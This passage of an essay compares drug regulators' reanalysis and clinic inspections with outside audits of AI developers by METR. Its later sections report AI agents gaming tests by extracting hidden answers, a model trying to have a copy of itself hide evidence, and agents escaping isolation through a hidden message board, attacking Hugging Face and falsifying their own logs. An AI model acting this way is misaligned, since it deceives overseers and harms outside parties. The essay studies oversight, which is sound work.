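The re-judging also had weaknesses. GSK paid for it and supplied the files, and members of RECORD's original steering committee helped write it up. *Report on the RECORD Trial Released* (Husten, 2013) quotes Nissen as saying, "Duke could only adjudicate what was provided to them by GSK." At the 2013 advisory meeting, Marciniak said the FDA itself should have sent Duke the data, according to BioCentury's *FDA defends RECORD data* (2013). Some clinics had disbanded their research teams, and some countries' rules blocked access to records, so the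 search for lost patients added only 328 person-years of follow-up to more than 25,000. Duke's physicians could not re-judge heart attacks that clinics had never reported, and they thought 35% of the events had too little information for a confident ruling.

The FDA's reviewers mostly accepted Duke's findings. One called the work on deaths comprehensive but said that careful analysis could not make up for a weak trial design, according to CardioExchange's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013). Pink Sheet's *Avandia Committee Gives Split Vote To Drug, But FDA Clear Winner* reported a similar view among members of the June 2013 panel, who were reassured about the trial's findings but still unsure about the drug's effect on the heart.

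In November 2013 the FDA announced that it was lifting the prescribing restrictions. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) quotes the agency as saying that its level of concern was "considerably reduced". The FDA (2015) ended the remaining safety programme two years later. GSK had been cleared of the charge that RECORD's count was slanted, but the evidence for the drug's safety was weaker, since the heart attack result still allows for anything from a 20% reduction in risk to a 59% increase.

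### Can a regulator manage without the raw data?

European practice gives some reason to doubt that reanalysis is worth the trouble. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) does not receive patient-level data by default, though its drug committee can ask for them (Rueckbeil, 2024, *Clinical trials raw data pilot*). Its assessors have worked mainly from the sponsor's summaries and study reports. If reanalysis often uncovered serious problems, we would expect the EMA to have approved many drugs that the FDA turned down.

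The FDA and the EMA rarely reached different decisions. Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, a team drawn from both agencies, compared decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. The agencies agreed on 91% of first decisions, according to a legal commentary co-written by Paquet, and on 98% after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a second look. They still disagreed on two drugs, corifollitropin alfa and ataluren, which only the EMA approved. The FDA had at first refused eight others that the EMA accepted, but it later approved all eight, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

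The high agreement rate is weak evidence about what raw data add, because both agencies approve most of the applications they review. If each approved 95% of applications, independently of the other, they would agree about 90% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²).

The EMA may also benefit from the FDA's scrutiny. A company that wants to sell a drug in both markets knows that American reviewers will rerun its analysis, so it has a reason to avoid careless or slanted work before it applies anywhere. More of the applications went to the FDA first, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *EMA, FDA Analysis Shows High Degree of Alignment in Drug Approvals*, so some problems may have surfaced before the file reached Europe. The EMA says that joint expert groups on subjects such as biostatistics and cancer drugs may have brought the two agencies' thinking closer together. Nobody has measured how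 much the prospect of FDA review deters poor analyses, though. A fair test would need drugs whose sponsors never expected to apply to the FDA.

A count of approvals also leaves out what each agency approved the drug for. The olaparib decision would count as an approval with or without the FDA's limit to patients with the BRCA variation, but that limit determines who takes the drug. Doses and warnings can also differ without changing the count. Citeline's *EMA And FDA Claim 'High Concordance' In Approval Decisions* reported that when the agencies reached different decisions, they had usually interpreted the same evidence of effectiveness differently or received different data.

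Later comparisons show wider gaps. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* found that a third of the FDA's 814 approvals for rare diseases between 2011 and 2023 had no EMA authorisation for the same use. But companies do not always apply to both agencies, so many of these gaps may reflect business decisions. The agencies disagreed more clearly about rosiglitazone, which the EMA suspended in September 2010 while the FDA kept it on sale and ordered the re-judging of the RECORD trial. The FDA's approach gave a better answer on whether the trial's count was wrong, but it took three years, during which patients could still take a drug that might have been dangerous.

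The EMA has moved towards the FDA's practice. In September 2022 it began a pilot in which sponsors could choose to submit patient-level data with their applications. The EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. In a survey of participants, 83% saw a benefit for at least one aspect of assessment, such as a better understanding of the application or fewer questions for the company. 93% saw a benefit for choosing which clinics to inspect.

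These are participants' opinions, and it takes little to see value in "at least one" aspect. They don't show how often the data changed a decision. Participants also thought in-depth reanalysis helped most when an application was complex or when the balance of benefit and risk was in dispute. The extra work did not seem to delay assessments, but the national agencies that share the EMA's work were short of people who could program and interpret the analyses. The EMA therefore suggested simple standard analyses for every application and more detailed ones for selected applications.

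By June 2025 the pilot had included ten applications, according to the EMA's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025). The agency has extended it until further notice. The European Commission has proposed making the data a standard part of new applications, under a law that the EMA expects in 2028 at the earliest. European regulators who have tried working with raw data seem to want more of it, which is some evidence that it is useful to them, although the pilot can't show that patients are better off.

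### Three scores for one AI model

Outside evaluators have little to reanalyse without the transcripts of a developer's own tests. The closest they usually come to a reanalysis is running their own tests and checking how much the result depends on the scoring. When METR did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended almost entirely on the scoring.

METR could use the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions, both through an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the software that runs the model as a coding agent, and a set of updated answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's safety claims.

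METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, its usual measure of how much a model can do on its own. To get one, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then has the model attempt the same tasks. Models tend to succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

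1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A time horizon of ten hours therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured in human working time. The model itself may finish in minutes.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on a single estimate. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or breaks the rules of the task to get a better score. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software, and noted that the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat.

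| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If b is 1, a model would complete about 22% of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week if its horizon is 11.3 hours, and about 87% if its horizon is 270 hours.

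The choice resembles the painkiller trial's problem with patients who drop out. Scoring every cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be wrong. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes data on some of the longest tasks, and without that data METR had too little to say where the curve crosses one half. The results are also uncertain because any cheating that METR missed was counted as honest success.

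METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this judgment on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. A skeptic who suspects concealment would point out that the developer supplied part of this evidence, and one who suspects hype could object to any headline about a 270-hour model. METR published all three estimates, so both can at least see how much the scoring method changed the result, but they would need the transcripts to rescore the attempts themselves.

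METR's reading of the model's behaviour was more debatable. In some of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured because OpenAI had caught the incidents through extensive monitoring, had not trained the model to hide such thoughts from its chain of thought, and had told METR about them. METR therefore expected that worse tendencies would be noticed too. It added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

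Both inferences depend on what share of misbehaviour OpenAI's monitoring catches. If it catches nearly everything, a well-behaved model is reassuring, but if it catches only the clumsy cases, METR can infer little about the rest from the incidents it has. METR acknowledged that an ordinary test before release can't determine that share, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

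OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to review and approve METR's post before it was published. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. It was also free to publish anything that depended only on information that is now public. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An FDA reviewer doesn't need the drug sponsor's consent to act on an unwelcome conclusion.

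### One missing answer in a survey of sixteen

A month earlier, METR had published a review that came closer to reanalysis in the FDA's sense, because it examined evidence the developer had gathered. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The worry is that a model able to do AI research by itself could speed up progress in AI or other dangerous fields faster than anyone could manage. Most of Anthropic's tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

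Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company arrived at that figure. Eleven people chose the lowest option, "unlikely". The other five gave different answers, so Anthropic asked them what they had meant. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. But the company told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", when the accurate result was fifteen answers of "unlikely" and one blank.

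The miscount mattered less than the problems with the survey itself. The lowest option covered any chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who thought it practically zero would have ticked the same box. The survey included a statement that it was a main input for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers suggested more risk, which could shift the results in one direction. METR saw no sign that these people were strongly pressured, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Its own experiments on how AI affects programmers had also made it doubt that people judge such effects well.

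METR also found gaps in the argument. A model that ran every experiment while humans chose the direction would fall short of full automation but could still speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that a model unable to automate AI research would be unable to automate fields such as biology. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an explicit argument, preferably with evidence.

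METR concluded that the report's evidence did not support its claim, and that it would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and, as in its earlier review, the model's record in public use. No credible report had emerged of the model automating a whole field of research. This outside evidence was available only because Anthropic had already released the model. A reviewer deciding before release would have had only the survey, and METR wrote that in that case it would have asked for much more information.

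The review began on 6 March, and METR sent Anthropic its list of objections on 25 March. METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey, and dropped that objection from its updated review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to limit the company's control to redacting sensitive information.

METR learned about the blank answer because Anthropic told it. Under the FDA's approach, Anthropic would have handed over a file with sixteen rows, showing each person's first answer, any later answer and the exchange in between. A reviewer could have found the blank answer in a few minutes without relying on Anthropic to mention it.

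## Inspecting the sites where drug trials are run

Even a file with every answer to Anthropic's survey could not have proved that sixteen people filled in the form. Drug regulators have the same problem with patient-level data. Each row records what a clinic reported, and a statistician who reanalyses the file has to assume that each row describes a real patient.

A dishonest investigator can easily invent a patient by entering a made-up age, weight, visit dates and normal blood results on a case report form. The entries pass the sponsor's software checks for plausible values and correctly ordered dates, and the patient then counts in every later analysis. Invented patients who never fall ill also make a drug look safer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 real patients on a new drug suffer liver damage, compared with 5 of 1,000 on an older one. If clinics add 250 healthy invented patients to each group,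 the rate on the new drug drops from 2% to 1.6%, and the gap between the drugs shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to 1.2.

Statisticians sometimes notice that a clinic's numbers are suspiciously regular, but someone usually has to visit the clinic and ask for a patient's chart to find out whether the patient existed. The FDA makes these visits through its Bioresearch Monitoring programme.

### How the FDA chooses which clinics to visit

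*Clinical Research* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the FDA's inspection programme. The FDA has no complete list of the people who run drug trials. One of its databases lists more than 350,000 investigators, many of whom took part in only one study. The agency therefore picks most of the clinics it inspects from the list in a company's application, and by then the trial is generally over. GAO estimated that 77% of inspections supported the review of an application. The rest were routine checks of ethics committees or followed up complaints and reports of misconduct. The FDA's drug centre receives 600 to 800 of these complaints and reports a year.

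One application can name hundreds of investigators. The FDA uses a tool that ranks them on 23 attributes, including how many patients they enrolled, how well the drug worked at their clinic, how many patients died or had severe side effects, and whether anyone has complained. Staff then generally choose three to five to inspect. They may also inspect the sponsor or the contract research organisation, a firm the sponsor hires to run all or part of a trial.

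The FDA inspects clinics abroad less often than American ones. In the applications for which GAO had data, about two thirds of the investigators worked outside the United States, but most inspections of investigators were domestic. FDA officials said that results from American patients better show how a drug works alongside American medical care, and that domestic visits make better use of limited staff. Both reasons are reasonable, but a dishonest clinic abroad is still more likely to escape inspection.

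### What the inspectors look at

A 2022 law specified what the FDA may see. According to the FDA's final guidance, *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (December 2025), a clinic or company must give inspectors access to all paper and electronic records covered by the inspection. It must also give them access to the computer systems that hold, analyse, process or transfer the information, and to the facilities and equipment that produced it. The law still protects trade secrets, and inspections must take place at reasonable times and within reasonable limits.

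The FDA usually announces a visit, mainly to make sure the right records and people will be there. It gives up to five days' notice, according to *Clinical Investigator Site Inspections*, a talk by an FDA physician (Coquia, 2023). Clinics abroad generally get more notice because the inspectors need clearance from the host country. When the FDA is following up a complaint, it generally arrives unannounced.

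The inspectors show their credentials and interview the investigator about how the sponsor chose the clinic, how the clinic found its patients and what went wrong during the trial. They tour the examination rooms, the laboratory space and the drug storage area. They then read the study's files, which include correspondence with the sponsor and the ethics committee, reports by the sponsor's monitors, and records of how much of the drug arrived. They also read the patients' files, which include consent forms, laboratory reports, progress notes and records of each dose.

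Inspectors mainly compare the clinic's original records with the data that the sponsor sent to the FDA, a task called source data verification. They concentrate on the primary outcome, side effects, laboratory results and departures from the protocol. If the woman's chart in the invented painkiller trial describes a heart attack but the dataset lists chest pain, inspectors find the discrepancy during this comparison. In instructions from 2008, the FDA told inspectors to copy any records that disagreed and not to judge the science themselves.

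Inventing a patient is harder when there are so many records to fake. The investigator has to forge a signature on the consent form, account for doses that nobody took and produce reports from a laboratory that may keep its own copies. Any of these records can expose the fraud, and almost none of them would be in the dataset.

### What happens after the visit

At the closing meeting, inspectors discuss what they found and, if necessary, hand over a Form 483, a written list of objectionable conditions. The clinic does not have to reply, but the FDA generally considers a written response that arrives within 15 business days before it decides what to do. Staff at the agency's headquarters then put the inspection in one of three classes, which the FDA publishes:

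- **No action indicated:** the inspectors found nothing objectionable, or nothing serious enough to justify a further step.
- **Voluntary action indicated:** they found problems, but the FDA leaves the clinic to correct them.
- **Official action indicated:** the problems are serious enough for regulatory action, such as a warning letter or proceedings to disqualify the investigator from future trials.

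The FDA decides separately what to do with the data. Reviewers can exclude a clinic's patients, repeat the analysis without them to see whether the conclusion changes, or ask for more information or further inspections. They can do this even if the clinic broke no rule. GAO gives the example of a clinic that applied a vaguely worded protocol inconsistently. The clinic did what the protocol allowed, but a reviewer might still not trust its results.

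A preliminary FDA analysis found that reviewers recommended such a step for 21% of the brand-name applications that involved inspections in fiscal years 2015 to 2019. This suggests that inspections affect drug reviews much more often than the small number of official actions would imply. The figure includes simple requests for information, so it does not mean that a fifth of these applications contained bad data.

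### The numbers, and remote checks

The FDA classified 1,076 inspections across all its centres in fiscal 2024, according to its *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*. Of these, 609 were inspections of clinical investigators.

| Fiscal year | Investigator inspections classified | No action | Voluntary action | Official action | Official action, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
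| 2020 | 544 | 429 | 110 | 5 | 0.9% |
| 2021 | 437 | 350 | 82 | 5 | 1.1% |
| 2022 | 504 | 408 | 87 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 681 | 536 | 136 | 9 | 1.3% |
| 2024 | 609 | 484 | 110 | 15 | 2.5% |

The last column is not a rate of fraud, because official action can also follow from poor consent procedures or from enrolling ineligible patients. The results also do not describe clinics in general, because the FDA aims its visits at clinics it considers risky. *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the programme again passed 1,000 inspections in 2025 and that all ten of its warning letters that year went to clinical investigators.

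During the pandemic, the FDA began to check some sites remotely by requesting documents and holding video meetings. In its metrics, the agency describes these assessments as useful but "not equivalent" to an on-site inspection. Inspectors interviewed by GAO explained that a clinic has time to edit a requested document or create a new one before sending it. Seven of the fifteen inspectors said that getting and reading the files could take as long as a visit or longer. Nine preferred visits, and none preferred remote assessments. Two thought remote assessments could suit ethics committees, whose inspections involve a standard set of documents. The FDA completed 35 remote assessments of clinical investigators in 2021 and none in 2024.

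### 407 patients at one clinic in Alabama

The case of the antibiotic telithromycin, which Aventis (later Sanofi-Aventis) sold as Ketek, shows that an inspection can uncover problems and still lead to little action. To answer questions about the drug's safety, the company ran Study 3014, which compared Ketek with an older antibiotic in more than 24,000 patients at over 1,800 sites. The busiest site was the practice of Anne Kirkman Campbell, a doctor who worked alone in rural Alabama and had never taken part in an FDA-regulated trial. She enrolled 407 patients between November 2001 and January 2002, according to the warning letter in Fierce Biotech's *FDA Sends Sanofi Warning Letter for Ketek Study*. The company paid $400 a patient, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

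Aventis had hired a contract research organisation, PPD, to monitor the clinics. After two days at Campbell's practice, a PPD employee was so worried that she called the study's ethics committee on 21 February 2002 and asked it to protect the patients. The ethics committee did nothing, according to a statement at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, and neither it nor Aventis alerted the FDA.

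The FDA found out for itself in a routine inspection, which its disqualification notice to Campbell dates to 15–24 October 2002. The inspection raised concerns about invented patients, made-up data and the enrolment of people who did not qualify. Campbell had forged documents to support a patient who did not exist. *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from Senator Grassley's office, adds that she had enrolled patients when the clinic was closed, and that consent forms had altered dates and inconsistent signatures. A reviewer with only the trial's dataset could not have examined the consent forms and would have had no reason to know the clinic's opening hours.

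A grand jury indicted Campbell in August 2003. She pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud that October, and in March 2004 a judge sentenced her to 57 months in prison. She also had to pay a $557,251 fine and reimburse Aventis $925,774, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* (2007) reports.

The problems extended beyond Alabama. FDA inspectors visited ten of the study's sites and recommended four for criminal investigation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The ten included some of the busiest sites, so we can't conclude that 40% of all 1,800 were corrupt. But Scoop's *Lawmakers Demand Answers About Ketek From FDA* quotes an internal FDA memo of 25 March 2004 that described "multiple instances of fraud" and concluded that the agency could not vouch for data from any site in the study.

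By then the FDA had presented the study to a panel of outside advisers without telling them that criminal investigators had begun looking into Campbell's clinic about two months earlier. The agency approved the drug in April 2004 and was still citing the study in public safety information in January 2006. Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence* summarises two defences that agency officials later gave. They said they had kept the problems from the panel to avoid compromising the investigation, and that the approval did not rely on the study, which they had searched only for findings that would count against the drug.

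The second defence is reasonable up to a point. A reviewer can take a warning sign seriously even in an unreliable study. But a study with invented patients and unreported side effects will contain fewer warning signs than it should, so finding none offers little reassurance. The panel could not take this into account because nobody had told it about the fraud.

The FDA did not send Aventis a warning letter until October 2007. The agency had found no evidence that Aventis promptly made the offending investigators comply or removed them, even though the company's own audits and PPD's visits had documented serious violations. A sponsor's monitors can do much of an inspector's work, but Aventis's monitors could not make the company act on what they found.

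### The odds of catching a dishonest clinic

With three to five visits for each application, the FDA will miss most bad clinics if it chooses at random. Suppose that 3 of a trial's 100 clinics falsify data and inspectors visit 4. The chance that all four are honest is

(97/100) × (96/99) × (95/98) × (94/97) ≈ 0.88

so the inspectors have about a 12% chance of visiting at least one dishonest clinic. With 10 visits the chance rises to 27%. They would need 21 visits for a better than even chance, and 63 to reach 95%. These figures also assume that an inspector always recognises falsified data, which is optimistic.

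Targeting visits can improve the odds a good deal. If the FDA's ranking puts 20 of the 100 clinics in a high-risk group, and that group includes two of the three dishonest ones, four visits within it have a 37% chance of finding at least one. In Study 3014, ten random visits would have had about a 0.6% chance of including Campbell's practice. But Campbell worked alone and enrolled 407 patients in three months, so the practice would have stood out on any list that ranked clinics by enrolment. Ranking would help much less against a more careful fraudster who invented a dozen patients with unremarkable results.

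Inspecting the largest clinics also makes sense when nobody suspects fraud, because bad data from them can distort a trial's results the most. Campbell's patients made up about 1.7% of the study, roughly thirty times the average clinic's share.

Inspections can also prevent fraud by making investigators fear getting caught. At $400 a patient, Campbell's 407 patients would have brought in about $163,000. Her fine and repayment came to nearly $1.5 million. If a doctor had a 4% chance of being inspected, and inspection always led to conviction, the expected loss would be about $59,000. That alone would not deter someone who cared only about money unless the chance of conviction rose above about 11%. Prison and the end of a medical career are much stronger deterrents, but they also depend on investigators believing that an inspector might come. Inspection records cannot show how much fraud this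 fear prevents, because inspectors can find only fraud that has been committed.

### ARISTOTLE, and what journal readers learn

Falsified data from one site rarely affect a large trial's main result, but they can affect a claim that barely reaches statistical significance. ARISTOTLE compared the blood thinner apixaban, sold as Eliquis, with the older drug warfarin in 18,201 patients with an irregular heartbeat. The results, published in 2011, showed 603 deaths on apixaban and 669 on warfarin, a hazard ratio of 0.89 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 0.998. The interval stops just short of 1, so moving a few deaths from one group to the other could have left the company unable to claim that apixaban saves lives.

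The FDA learned of falsified records at a site in China. In June 2012 it declined to approve the drug for these patients until the companies behind it supplied more information on how they had managed and verified the trial's data. It approved the drug that December. Doubts about one site were a much greater threat to the claim about deaths than to the benefit in preventing strokes, which was less fragile, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

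Doctors who rely on journals seldom learn about the serious problems that inspectors find at trial sites. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, studied this in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015). He used FDA documents from 1998 to 2013 to identify 57 published trials in which inspectors had found serious problems at a site. In 22 of them, the problems included false information. Only three of the 78 journal articles that resulted from the trials mentioned what the inspectors had found.

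Seife could count only the trials he could identify from the documents the FDA had released. The study also does not show that the other 75 articles reached wrong conclusions, since a bad clinic may have contributed very few patients. But readers could not judge that for themselves, because the articles did not mention the bad clinics.

### Fewer inspections and milder verdicts

GAO's main concern was that FDA inspections of clinical research on drugs had fallen 45%, from 976 in fiscal 2017 to 537 in fiscal 2022. The number of applications had not changed, so reviewers had less evidence from inspections for each one. FDA officials blamed the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors.

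The number of inspections has partly recovered. The FDA's metrics for fiscal 2024 list about 660 inspections of the kinds GAO counted, roughly a third below the 2017 peak. The comparison is approximate because the FDA's metrics count inspections by the date of final classification, while GAO counted them by the date of inspection.

The programme had 102 inspectors in fiscal 2023. Officials told GAO it would need about 220 to fully meet the agency's needs. Inspectors spend half their time travelling and can earn more in industry. A new recruit may need up to a year of training before carrying out even basic domestic inspections alone. About 30% of investigator inspections between fiscal 2018 and July 2023 ran past the date the drug centre had requested.

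GAO also found that reviewers at the drug centre's headquarters often overruled the inspectors. Between fiscal 2012 and 2020, inspectors recommended official action after 381 inspections. The reviewers agreed in 158 cases and chose a milder classification in the other 223, or 59%. They raised a milder recommendation to official action in only 55 cases. Six of the fifteen inspectors GAO interviewed felt that some offenders were escaping responsibility.

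The FDA answered that a clinic may later produce documents it could not find during the visit, and that the same conduct can break one protocol and comply with another. It also said that the classification measures rule violations, and that the review team can discard doubtful data whatever the classification. These explanations could account for many of the changes, but GAO's totals cannot show how many. To find out, someone would have to reread a sample of the 223 files without knowing the final decision.

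Report deadlines give inspectors a reason to be lenient from the start. Four inspectors told GAO that they had five days, including their supervisor's review, to finish a report recommending official action, compared with the usual 30 days for other reports. The FDA sets the shorter deadline so that warning letters go out promptly, but an inspector with a borderline case can avoid the rush by recommending a milder classification.

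For generic drugs, the rules themselves limit what inspections can achieve. A company that wants to sell a generic usually has to show only that the body absorbs it like the original. For most of these studies, the regulations do not require the people running them to follow the protocol or keep the study's records. Inspectors can report missing records for reviewers to consider, but generally cannot cite them as a violation. The right to inspect records is much less useful without a duty to keep them. The FDA has had a revision of these rules on its public agenda since 2020, but it had postponed the draft five times by the time of GAO's report.

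GAO's only formal recommendation was that the FDA find out which of its efforts to recruit and keep inspectors were working. The FDA agreed, but in July 2025 it told GAO it could not give a detailed update while broader policy was under review.

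## Examining an AI developer from inside

The closest equivalent of a trial site at an AI developer is a set of computer systems and the people who run them. An evaluator who can only send inputs to the model has no access to either. One system stores the model's checkpoints, the versions saved during training. Another runs the tests and keeps the transcripts. Usage logs record who used which model and when, and staff write up incidents, where a model did something it should not have done. Employees also remember things that nobody wrote down, such as which results the team argued about.

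### What an outsider cannot check

A developer may test an early version of a model and then keep training it, so readers can't tell from a published score whether the company tested the model it released. An evaluator inside the company can check by comparing the files that hold each version's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A standard program computes a short fingerprint of each file, and changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so if the fingerprints match, the files are almost certainly identical. The evaluator still has to compare the settings, because the same weights can behave differently with other hidden instructions or with a safety filter switched off.

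An evaluator needs the test system's logs to check that the company ran its tests as described. Suppose the company reports a success rate from 50 attempts, but the logs list 70. The other 20 may have failed because of a broken tool, but someone without the logs would not know to ask about them.

Missing incidents are harder to find. Moody (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI seemed to have known about this for many months before disclosing it. An evaluator with the company's logs could take a random sample, search it for misbehaviour, and look up each case in the incident file. If the sample contained ten cases and the file listed only six of them, the file would probably be missing many others too.

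Developers also use models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. The public can't see when staff started using such a model or what they let it do.

### Four companies in one pilot

METR's Frontier Risk Report was an attempt to examine this internal use at several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of waiting for it to release a model, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

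Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the technology was improving. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the evidence METR added included results from six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and eight open-ended challenges. METR also studied incidents drawn from public documents, its own tests, and private reports from companies. A METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents.

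METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to veto the text.

The report examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. They could not have made it highly robust against a company's efforts to find it and shut it down, although METR expected this to change substantially within months. METR said its broad analysis and deep access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

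METR disclosed the concessions it made to get this access. Any company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information, so it could read its private report, dislike it and withdraw. If six companies had joined and two had left, readers would still have seen a report on four. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out, much as doctors could not see unpublished antidepressant trials.

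The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it called this judgment subjective. Companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report.

METR depends on good relations with the companies and acknowledged that this affected its decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. It objected to relatively few redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out a weak claim can be good editing, but a reader who suspects concealment would want to know which claims METR considered too weak, and a customer choosing between two companies would want the comparisons.

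### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test with tens of thousands of AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task on their own. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate on its premises. They describe what they had to work with in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 29 July, they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and the researchers planned to spend two days on them. After they raised doubts about how OpenAI had selected the data, it invited them back twice in August. They spent six days there in total.

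On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in, so nobody could use them to work out how many agents had seen the message board but stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought. The team also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Returning let the team correct a mistake, because it learned only on the third visit that a term it had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

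The researchers also tested whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If 5% of the board's messages had come from agents missing from the set, the chance of tracing all 100 would have been 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the team had records of only a little over 90% of that activity. OpenAI also supplied the board's data, so this check could not have detected the removal of the same agents from both sources. Hugging Face's account was a more independent check, and it matched OpenAI's on the date the attack ended, 13 July.

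An AI agent may be able to alter the log of its own actions, whereas a patient in a drug trial can seldom rewrite the hospital chart. Agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler cases.

The researchers could not have read all the transcripts themselves. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, each about three quarters of a word, they would total nearly three billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need almost a century of full-time work to read them. The team therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. METR caught several errors in this analysis, expected that others remained, and worried that the summaries described the agents too charitably. GPT-5.6 Sol was also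 one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

The Decoder reported that METR had separately set out what an investigator of such an incident needs. The team at OpenAI had some of those things.

| What METR thinks an investigator needs | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
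| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | No searches, because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either.

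The most serious limit was the scope. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. OpenAI had disclosed that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May onwards and that its own systems remained compromised after 13 July, but the investigators could not look into either. They also could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. Readers therefore learned much more about one week in July than about whether that week was unusual.

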